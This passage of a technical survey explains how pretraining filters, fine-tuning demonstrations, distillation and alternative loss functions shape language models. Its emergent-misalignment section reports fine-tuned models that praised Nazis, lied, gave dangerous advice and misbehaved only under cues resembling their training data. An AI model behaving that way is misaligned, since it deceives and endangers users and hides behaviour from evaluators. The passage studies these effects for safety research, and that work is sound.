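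Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion with an approach that adds text and labels it. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had a language model use it to write short first-person comments on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. A special marker introduced each comment, and the comments made up only 0.55 percent of the tokens. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

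Models that saw the comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Seeing the same comments only in midtraining did not improve models' choices in these dilemmas, but those models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) at least as well. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points with a 1.7-billion-weight model to 19 points with the larger one. This advantage also depended on the fine-tuning examples showing the same character as the comments.

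The two results may be compatible. Documents added late in training can teach a model the expected answers if they closely resemble the test questions, while learning to apply principles to new situations may take longer exposure. But this is a guess, because the studies differ in so many other ways.

### Removing dangerous knowledge and keeping bad text

Developers can filter pretraining text to keep a model from learning something. As the birthday example showed, a model can't reliably state an arbitrary fact that it has never read. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this to open-weight models by filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. Anyone can download and fine-tune these models, so their safeguards need to withstand further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than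 ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced ability in the unwanted field more in larger models. Developers of biological models also use filtering. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. However, no filter can stop a user from putting the missing facts into the prompt. Such filters may also remove accurate, well-written text, because they select text for its danger regardless of its quality.

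Removing toxic text from pretraining data can backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent of the total, and they trained two models at each level. As expected, more 4chan text made the base models more toxic.

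The researchers then found directions in the network's internal activations that distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and pushed the activations away from toxicity while the model was writing. With this correction, a model trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than one trained on none, though too much 4chan text made the output more toxic again. A moderate amount also slightly improved the model's general knowledge.

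In a toy network that has to represent 12 features in four dimensions, the features can't all have separate directions, so they overlap. A feature that is rare in the training data overlaps more with the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing a model away from it may therefore disturb unrelated concepts as well.

The documents about badly behaved AI had a similar effect in the study by Tice and colleagues. Models trained on them throughout pretraining had a bad behavior rate of 21 percent after later training, compared with 34 percent for models trained on ordinary text. But when such documents appeared only near the end of pretraining, the rate after later training was about 42 percent. Bad text seems to help only if something later corrects for it, and the correction needs its own criterion. Li and colleagues, for example,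 needed examples that people had marked as toxic or harmless to find their directions.

### Whose taste a filter encodes

Developers who filter for quality are implicitly ranking texts, as the weights w(x) show, but the ranking is crude. A filter that keeps both an excellent travel guide and a mediocre one doesn't rank them against each other, so the model follows their frequencies in the training text.

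Detoxify's scores reflect the judgments of the people who rated its training comments. Under the definition Korbak and colleagues adopt, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and might make someone leave a discussion. This standard is sensible for a comment section, but they applied it to every sentence of a general text collection, where a court transcript or a villain's dialogue in a novel may fail it. If the raters found one group's ordinary way of speaking rude, a filter based on their ratings would remove that group's writing along with the insults. Korbak and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2021) and Welbl and colleagues (2021) for the finding that less diverse training data can amplify social biases.

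Tice and colleagues built their keyword filter by hand and checked it against 529 documents they labelled themselves. They wanted it to catch every document about misbehaving AI, even if it also caught many unrelated ones. It removes any document containing "OpenAI" or "transformer", so it would probably remove a page about electrical transformers. It also removed a news report about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. The researchers accept these errors in an experiment but consider the filter unsuitable for training a real product.

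Developers sometimes choose pretraining text because it helps a model pass certain tests, so the choice reflects the taste of the people who wrote those tests. DCLM, the web collection that Tice and colleagues used, had been heavily tuned for popular benchmarks, including several of the seven they used to measure ability. They offer this as one reason why adding other documents lowered the scores.

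Unfiltered text also carries a standard, set by whoever writes the most. In the Australian collection, that is the people who write casual posts. A developer can at least state the criterion openly. Minder and colleagues partly did this with their constitution, which anyone can read and disagree with. But they used a classifier to identify harmful documents and a language model, Qwen3.5, to apply the constitution to each one, so some of the ranking remains hidden in those two networks' weights.

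## How the choice of demonstrations shapes a model

Fine-tuning uses so few examples that developers can read, edit or write every answer themselves. Their taste therefore influences the model more directly than it does in pretraining, where the collection is so large that only a program can sort it.

### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from question-and-answer forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 from the forum network Stack Exchange, and then dropped those that were too short, too long or in the first person. So both forum users' votes and the researchers' own rules had ranked these answers before training began.

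Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. Their best evidence is a small experiment on conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogue, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty dialogues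 can hardly teach a model to converse, so it must have learned most of that ability in pretraining.

Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples left the quality of its answers about the same, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

Zhou and colleagues also ran into the lack of a ranking standard when choosing which version of their model to keep. As fine-tuning continued, the model's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse, which normally means that training has gone on too long, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's own answers went up. Because perplexity didn't show when to stop, they chose the final version by hand, using 50 extra prompts.

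Fluent answers can still be wrong. In one published conversation, LIMA describes the first Moon landing in confident detail but wrongly has Buzz Aldrin step out before Neil Armstrong. A crowd worker comparing two answers might easily miss the error.

### Copying a stronger model

Demonstrations can come from a stronger model instead of people, which is a form of distillation. In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

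The imitation models did well in human ratings but much worse on benchmarks. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal or better. The table shows benchmark scores for the 13-billion-weight model on factual questions and news summaries. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary.

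| Model | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 27.3 |
| Fine-tuned on varied ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| Fine-tuned on ChatGPT answers for that task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

The varied conversations made the model worse at factual questions, but it did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13 percent of the time, and the imitation model 81 percent. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a numbered list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely inaccurate.

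The crowd workers were partly right, because the imitators did follow instructions much better than their base models and wrote less toxic text. But people without expertise tend to miss confident errors, and the researchers had left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. LIMA's 43 percent against GPT-4 comes from the same kind of comparison, so readers should treat it with the same caution.

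About 6,000 examples aimed at factual questions closed most of the gap to ChatGPT on those questions (third row of the table), so imitation can raise accuracy where the examples are concentrated. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied set of examples, or a better base model. They also repeated Goldberg's warning that imitating a model with more knowledge may teach the student model to guess.

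### Distilling reasoning

The success of distilled reasoning models has revised part of this result. In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models made by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. The new models solved competition mathematics problems far better than the originals. A change in style can't explain this improvement, because the answers to such problems are either right or wrong.

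*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews research that followed LIMA and agrees that much of what fine-tuning changes is superficial, but suggests that reasoning ability may be less superficial. Developers now also distil on text that the student model wrote. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a Qwen team report that this method reached a frontier mathematics score with roughly a tenth of the computation of reinforcement learning.

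These successes are better explained by the third row of the table than treated as evidence against the second. The examples are numerous and concentrate on one kind of task, and the base models are stronger than those of 2023. The examples also show the steps of the solution. A student that learns how R1 splits a problem into cases can use the method on other problems, whereas learning a painter's birthplace teaches it only about that painter. At least in mathematics, imitating a stronger model now transfers more than style. There is less reason to think that a small student can acquire a large teacher's store of facts this way.

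### Insecure code and general malice

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can also change a model's behaviour in ways that none of the examples show. In the first known case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code.

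The Decoder reported that the model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20 percent of the time, and that the original GPT-4o never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, so the 20 percent figure overstates how common the effect was. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* also favours a milder reading. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the paper's replica of the model proposed making kindness and understanding mandatory.

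Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause:

- Training on the same requests with secure code produced no misalignment.
- Training on only 500 different insecure examples produced little.
- When users asked for insecure code for educational purposes and the answers stayed identical, the model showed no misalignment.

The educational version is the most informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code, but the answers implied something different about their writer. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, but someone who slips it to an unsuspecting user is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. As the example of the atlases and casual posts showed, inferring what kind of writer produced a text helps a model predict it. Emergent misalignment may come from the same inference, applied to examples that all point to a bad writer.

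*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) supports a version of this account. The OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

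The OpenAI researchers then split the network's activations into separate features and looked for those that had grown stronger. Amplifying one of them, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. In their tests, further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

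Those tests may have missed some of the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training examples. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples still misbehaved after similar cues.

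Dubiński and colleagues also corrected the educational comparison. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data became misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The harmless context limited where the bad behaviour appeared but didn't prevent the model from learning it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that "persona" is the right concept. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning examples. Across 12 combinations of model and data, closer prompts drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average even though the content was the same. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced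 no such link with distance, so they argue that fine-tuning doesn't completely switch the model's character.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because it comes from the best-performing layer of each network and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and averaging usually strengthens a correlation. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before the fine-tuning could help predict which prompts would draw misaligned responses. The two accounts may be compatible if a model infers that the writer is bad mainly in contexts that resemble the examples.

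Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code showed it in both runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before its general behaviour had measurably worsened, so stopping early would have avoided most of the harm. Other data can cause more misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a rate of about 42 percent for a 32-billion-weight model trained on bad medical advice.

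Developers choosing demonstrations can't rely on a toxicity filter to catch the flawed code, because the code contains no insults or threats. A teacher model can also pass on problems. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which misalignment spread from one model to another through distillation.

### Can an imitator beat its demonstrators?

Verma states the common belief that an imitator can match whoever it learned from but never do better. His example is a model that learned to use a search engine from records of experts using one. It copied what searching looks like but stopped after one poor search, because it hadn't learned when a second was worthwhile. That model did worse than its demonstrators. Whether an imitator can exceed its demonstrators depends on how many there are and how the model chooses its output.

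Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that Verma is right in one case. Suppose k demonstrators each contribute equally to the examples for every question. If pᵢ is the distribution of answers from demonstrator i, a perfect imitator learns the average of these distributions. Its expected score R is then the average of their scores:

R(imitator) = (1/k) · Σ R(pᵢ) ≤ the best R(pᵢ)

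An imitator that samples from this distribution therefore can't beat the best demonstrator, and it equals the best only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

The result changes if the model always picks the most common choice. Suppose three chess players each face four positions, and the model learns from all of their moves.

| Position | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
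| 1 | Mistake | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Mistake | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Mistake | Right |
| 4 | Mistake | Same mistake | Same mistake | Mistake |

Each of the three players finds the right move in two positions out of four. In each of the first three positions, a different player is wrong and the other two are right. In the fourth, all three make the same mistake. A model that samples from their moves is right two thirds of the time in the first three positions and never in the fourth, so it also averages two out of four. A model that picks the most common move gets three out of four, because the majority is wrong only in the fourth position.

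The right move can be the most common one even if most players miss it. This happens if 30 percent of players find it and 10 percent make each of seven different mistakes. But if 40 percent make the same mistake, the model makes it every time, just as it always answered Sydney when most texts gave that answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real games. They trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included no ratings or scores for moves. Each network then played 300 games against a chess program, at a range of temperatures. At a temperature close to zero, where a network nearly always plays its most probable move, the networks trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At higher temperatures,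 their advantage over the players they were trained on disappeared.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The low temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by a strong chess program, by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder that other players at their level would have avoided.

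The third network, trained on players below 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were too similar to one another. In common positions, the stronger group's moves were indeed less varied than those of the weaker groups. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because there were only three groups.

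Their proof also assumes that every demonstrator answers every kind of question equally often, but people don't. Suppose a doctor and a mechanic each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 20 percent in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 55 percent. If each writes only about their own field, a model that imitates both scores 90 percent on the same mix, even with plain sampling. The model is better than either of them overall, though no better than the doctor on medicine.

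When a developer distils a single teacher, there are no other teachers' answers to outweigh its errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that picking the teacher's most common answer can still remove random errors, such as an occasional slip on a sum it usually gets right. The student will still learn any mistake the teacher makes consistently. Zhang and colleagues describe their effect as "just denoising of errors", and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

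## Objectives that match the examples in another way

After choosing the examples, a developer can still change how training measures the mismatch between them and the model. Cross-entropy is one measure, and researchers have proposed many others, mostly because models trained with cross-entropy write things that people would not. Some of these only produce a better copy of the examples, while a few also use a judgement from outside the examples about which outputs are good.

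### Forward and reverse KL

As before, q(x) is the share of examples that are the text x, and p(x) is the probability the model assigns to x.

forward KL = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

reverse KL = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse KL averages over the texts the model writes, rather than the texts people wrote, as forward KL does. Suppose the examples for a prompt are two good texts in equal numbers and an occasional bad one. A broad model spreads its probability too widely, and a narrow model nearly always writes the same good text.

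| | Good text A | Good text B | Bad text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Broad model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The broad model writes the bad text 30 times as often as people did. Forward KL weights that text by its share of the examples, only 0.01, while reverse KL weights it by the model's own probability of writing it, 0.30. The narrow model almost never writes good text B, which adds 1.93 to its forward KL but hardly affects its reverse KL.

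Reverse KL penalises text that is rare in the examples, and the bad text in the table happens to be rare. This can make reverse KL look like a measure of quality, since a reader who saw one output from each model would probably prefer the narrow model's. If the bad text and good text B swapped frequencies in the examples, a model that wrote the bad text 98 percent of the time would also have a reverse KL of 0.63.

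Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the model matches the examples exactly, so a network flexible enough to do that would end up the same under either. A less flexible network tends to produce some text that nobody would write if it is trained with forward KL, and only part of what people write if it is trained with reverse KL.

### Mixing the two directions

Reverse KL requires the actual value of q(x), which ordinary text doesn't supply. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, proposed a way around this. Their objective mixes the usual cross-entropy with a reversed one:

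−η · Σ q(x) log p(x) − (1 − η) · Σ p(x) log q(x)

The reversed part, reverse cross-entropy, is reverse KL without the term that favours variety. By itself, it is lowest when the model always writes the most frequent text. If 60 of 100 texts correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and 40 name Sydney, always answering Canberra gives a reverse cross-entropy of 0.51, while matching the frequencies gives 0.67. If the counts are swapped, always answering Sydney gives the lowest value, 0.51.

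To get rid of the unknown log q(x), Zhang and colleagues replace it with q(x) itself. The sum then becomes Σ p(x)q(x), which a program can estimate from the examples. After a further rough approximation, from whole texts to single tokens, the method comes down to multiplying the usual update for each token by

η + (1 − η) · p(token)

With η = 0.1, a token that the model already gave a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.91, and a token at 0.01 has a weight of 0.11. Training therefore reinforces tokens that were already likely under the model. This can bring the model closer to human writing because GPT-2, the model tested, gives human text a higher probability on average than its own samples. Too much reinforcement leads to the repetitive text that greedy decoding produces.

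Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, web pages and stories, using either ordinary training or MixCE. For the largest version on Wikipedia, MixCE raised perplexity from 18.2 to 23.4, which means the model was worse at predicting human text. But it also raised Mauve, a measure of how closely a collection of machine text resembles human text, from 0.75 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Crowdworkers who compared Wikipedia samples from the two methods preferred MixCE 135 times and ordinary training 85 times, with 95 ties. On stories they had no clear preference, although Mauve had improved there too.

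These comparisons used plain sampling. When the researchers tuned nucleus sampling for each model, ordinary training did about as well as MixCE on the automatic measures, so MixCE mostly builds in a correction that can also be made during decoding. The best η also varied between settings, and searching for it during pretraining would take too much compute.

### Training against a discriminator

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014, measure mismatch with a second network, the discriminator. It is trained to distinguish real examples from the model's output, while the model is trained to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real. SeqGAN applied the method to text in 2017. Because text consists of separate tokens, gradients can't pass from the discriminator back through the model's choices, as they can through the pixels of an image. SeqGAN therefore uses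 the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning.

The best possible discriminator gives each text the score

q(x) / (q(x) + p(x))

For the broad model in the table, the good texts score 0.59 and the bad one scores 0.03. These scores only compare how often people and the model write each text, although they again look like judgements of quality. Once the model matches the examples, every text scores 0.5, so the scores no longer rank the texts.

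Researchers hoped that GANs would write better text because they train on their own output and so avoid exposure bias. Early papers reported gains in quality, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that most of them had ignored variety. On a standard artificial task, where lower scores are better, the published scores of four GANs ranged from 6.91 to 8.74. A model trained by plain likelihood scored 9.40, and lowering its temperature to 0.4 improved this to 5.50 without further training. Near zero temperature it scored 4.58, even though a model at that setting writes the same thing over and over.

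Caccia and colleagues then varied the temperature of every model and compared quality at equal levels of variety. Plain likelihood training gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than the GANs, apart from a tie on artificial data with one variant that avoids reinforcement learning. They gave their own GAN 300 trials to find good settings, six times as many as they gave the likelihood model. They concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of training a GAN on text. *ScratchGAN*, the model in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

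### Lists of unwanted tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for particular tokens. At each position, the loss is

−log p(xₜ) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

where the sum runs over a list of unwanted tokens c. They listed every word that had already appeared in the text, except the one that really came next. A second stage let the model continue real openings and penalised the tokens in any phrase it repeated.

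The penalty changes which probabilities minimize the loss. Suppose people repeat a certain earlier word 20 percent of the time at some point in a text. With α = 1 and only that word on the list, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 11 percent. The model is then a deliberately inaccurate copy, because someone decided that repetition is bad. Unlikelihood training therefore contains a ranking criterion, although a very narrow one that depends on the judgement behind the list.

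Unlikelihood training greatly reduced repetition. With beam search, 52 percent of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's continuations were repeats, compared with 1.3 percent after both stages of unlikelihood training and 0.6 percent in human text. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's beam-search text to the ordinary model's in 82 percent of comparisons. They preferred it to text from nucleus sampling in 59 percent of comparisons, which was not a significant difference, but a group of language researchers preferred it 83 percent of the time.

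Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective for the repetition. Part of their evidence is that the model's top prediction was a recently used word 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the actual next word. This doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong, since even a perfect model of the biased coin would always have heads as its top prediction.

*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined the penalty with reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tried an unlikelihood objective in pretraining and made the outside judgement explicit by using an automatic score to choose which text to make less likely.

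### Trusting the model over the example

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already read a great deal, so an example it finds very improbable may be a mistake, or just one arbitrary way of putting something. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied losses that take this into account. Their family of losses for a token with probability p is

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

The loss (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability the model gives the example's token, approaches the usual −log p as α approaches 0 and equals 1 − p when α = 1. The gradient on that token's score has size p^α · (1 − p). When the token is very unlikely under the model, the gradient is therefore close to 1 with −log p but close to 0 with 1 − p.

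| Probability of the example's token | Push with −log p | Push with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The 1 − p loss is the part of MixCE that gives more weight to tokens the model already rates as probable, without the ordinary cross-entropy that Zhang and colleagues mixed in. They found that using this part alone made open-ended text degenerate. On mathematics, however, it did much better than ordinary cross-entropy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions and averaged its accuracy over five tests. The base model scored 20.2 percent, and fine-tuning raised this to 22.7 percent with ordinary cross-entropy and 36.5 percent with the 1 − p loss. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 38.2 percent when it skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, which suggests that those tokens were the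 main reason it had done poorly.

The advantage depended on how well pretraining had covered the subject. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the tokens of the mathematics examples an average probability of 0.81. For medical reasoning the average was about 0.50, and the two losses performed almost equally well. For puzzles with letters drawn out of keyboard characters, which are absent from pretraining text, the average was about 0.01, and the usual loss performed better, because a model can't learn a new subject if training ignores the tokens it gives a low probability.

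None of these objectives adds a criterion for quality. Like reverse cross-entropy, the average 1 − p loss is lowest when the model always gives the most common answer. The probabilities the model already assigns also affect how much each example influences training. In mathematics, those probabilities often favor the correct answer, which fits the earlier finding that likelihood ranks outputs fairly well when there is a correct answer.

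### Changing the target

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, show that many of these revised losses differ in just two choices. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving the example's token a probability of 1. The revised losses in effect push it towards a softer target:

Q = γ · (all probability on the example's token) + (1 − γ) · (some other distribution)

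The number γ sets how far to trust the example, and the other distribution determines where the remaining probability goes. For any loss on single tokens, the target for each token is its current probability minus the slope of the loss with respect to its score.

In the earlier example, "The soup was too salty", the model gives "hot" 0.40, "salty" 0.25, "thick" 0.20 and "cold" 0.15. The 1 − p loss sets γ to the model's probability for "salty", 0.25, and takes the rest of the target from the model's current distribution. The target for "salty" is 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.25, or about 0.44, and the target for "hot" is 0.30.

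Xie and colleagues point out that a low probability can mean either that the example is doubtful or that the model hasn't yet learned something it should, and the 1 − p loss reduces the push in both cases. Their method, Target-SFT, takes the remaining probability from a blend of the model and a teacher. If a teacher gives "salty" 0.6, "thick" 0.2 and the other two words 0.1 each, an equal blend raises the target for "salty" to 0.57 and lowers the target for "hot" to 0.16. They report that Target-SFT did better than the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and data they tried. The improvement still depends on the teacher's probabilities, so the method is a more careful way of combining the predictions of several imitators.

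### Adjusting to what the model can solve

Rollout-adaptive fine-tuning does add a criterion, which is whether the final answer is correct. In *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a problem several times during training, and a program checks its final answers. The share of correct attempts determines how much weight the expert's solution gets. The method adds the model's correct solutions to the training examples and discards the incorrect ones.

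Suppose the expert's weight can range from 0.5 to 2, each correct attempt has a weight of 1, and the model makes eight attempts. If two are correct, the expert's weight is 1.625, which is 45 percent of the total. If six are correct, it falls to 0.875, or 13 percent of the total. The model therefore follows the expert closely on hard problems and trains mostly on its own solutions to easy ones. RASFT also multiplies each token's weight by its probability, as the 1 − p loss does, and by a factor that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. To save computation, the model generates attempts only for problems of medium difficulty.

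The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DFT, another group's method, is essentially the same as the 1 − p loss.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.5% |
| DFT | 24.2% |
| RASFT without the model's own attempts | 25.1% |
| RASFT | 27.7% |

Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from reweighting the expert's tokens, which requires no checker. Checking the model's attempts added 2.7 percentage points. For the 7-billion-weight model, the full RASFT method beat DFT by only 0.3 points. Miao and colleagues present their method as supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is a weighted likelihood. But the checker ranks the model's solutions regardless of their frequency, so the method both imitates examples and selects for correctness.

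### On-policy distillation

If the demonstrator is another language model, its probabilities are available for any text, including text that the student wrote. This makes reverse KL practical. On-policy distillation repeats the following steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes, at each position, how probable it finds the student's next token.
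3. A program compares this with the student's own probability, usually as log p(student) − log p(teacher).
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average difference, and the student writes new answers.

If the student chose a token with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the student's log probability minus the teacher's is 2.3, so training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the difference is −0.47. The sum of these differences, averaged over many of the student's answers, is the reverse KL from student to teacher.

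Like DAgger, the method corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes led to. It gives feedback on every token, while a check of the final answer gives one result for the whole solution. The loss compares only probabilities, so it has no ranking criterion of its own. But if reinforcement learning has shaped the teacher's probabilities, the student indirectly learns the preferences built into the teacher's reward.

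On-policy distillation has become common. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists documentation for it from two training toolkits, verl and Tinker, and a report on Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model whose developers combined on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites papers from as recently as September 2026.

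Many of the strongest models are closed, so other developers can see their text but not their probabilities. According to *SODA* (2026), the standard approach is to fine-tune on that text. Another approach reuses the discriminator from text GANs. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to score answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, above the student's, and used the score as the student's reward. The student and the discriminator both first trained on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, and skipping this warm-up for either one worsened the results.

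With Qwen2.5-14B as the student, the average grade on held-out chat prompts was 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers, and 52.1 after adversarial training. GPT-5-Chat got 51.7. The grades probably miss something, since they put a much smaller student above its teacher. The researchers had also used the grader, GPT-4o, to choose which version of each student to keep. Human judgments are better evidence for adversarial training. In almost all comparisons, judges preferred the adversarially trained student more than half of the time and the alternative less than 30 percent of the time.

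Ye and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. The best possible discriminator of this kind scores a text by log [q(x) / p(x)], where q is now the teacher and p the student, so a frozen discriminator's scores become outdated as the student changes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly finds that the reward depends on which student answers the discriminator was trained on. It also mentions methods in which the teacher scores the student's answers or a program writes a grading rubric for each prompt. These methods rank the answers, but the ranking may not match how often the teacher writes each one.

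### When the teacher makes random mistakes

Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss is hard to beat when the expert is clean and the learner can represent it. Yet on-policy distillation often does better in practice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that assumes a noisy expert. At each step, this expert acts as a clean expert would with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner sees only the noisy expert but has to do as well as the clean one.

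With fixed examples, the number that the learner needs can grow in proportion to

1 / (1 − η)^(H+2)

where H is the length of the text. At 20 percent noise, this factor is about 1,600 for 31 steps and nearly 8 billion for 100. At 1 percent noise, it is only 2.8 for 100 steps, so the trouble starts when the expert makes about one mistake or more per text.

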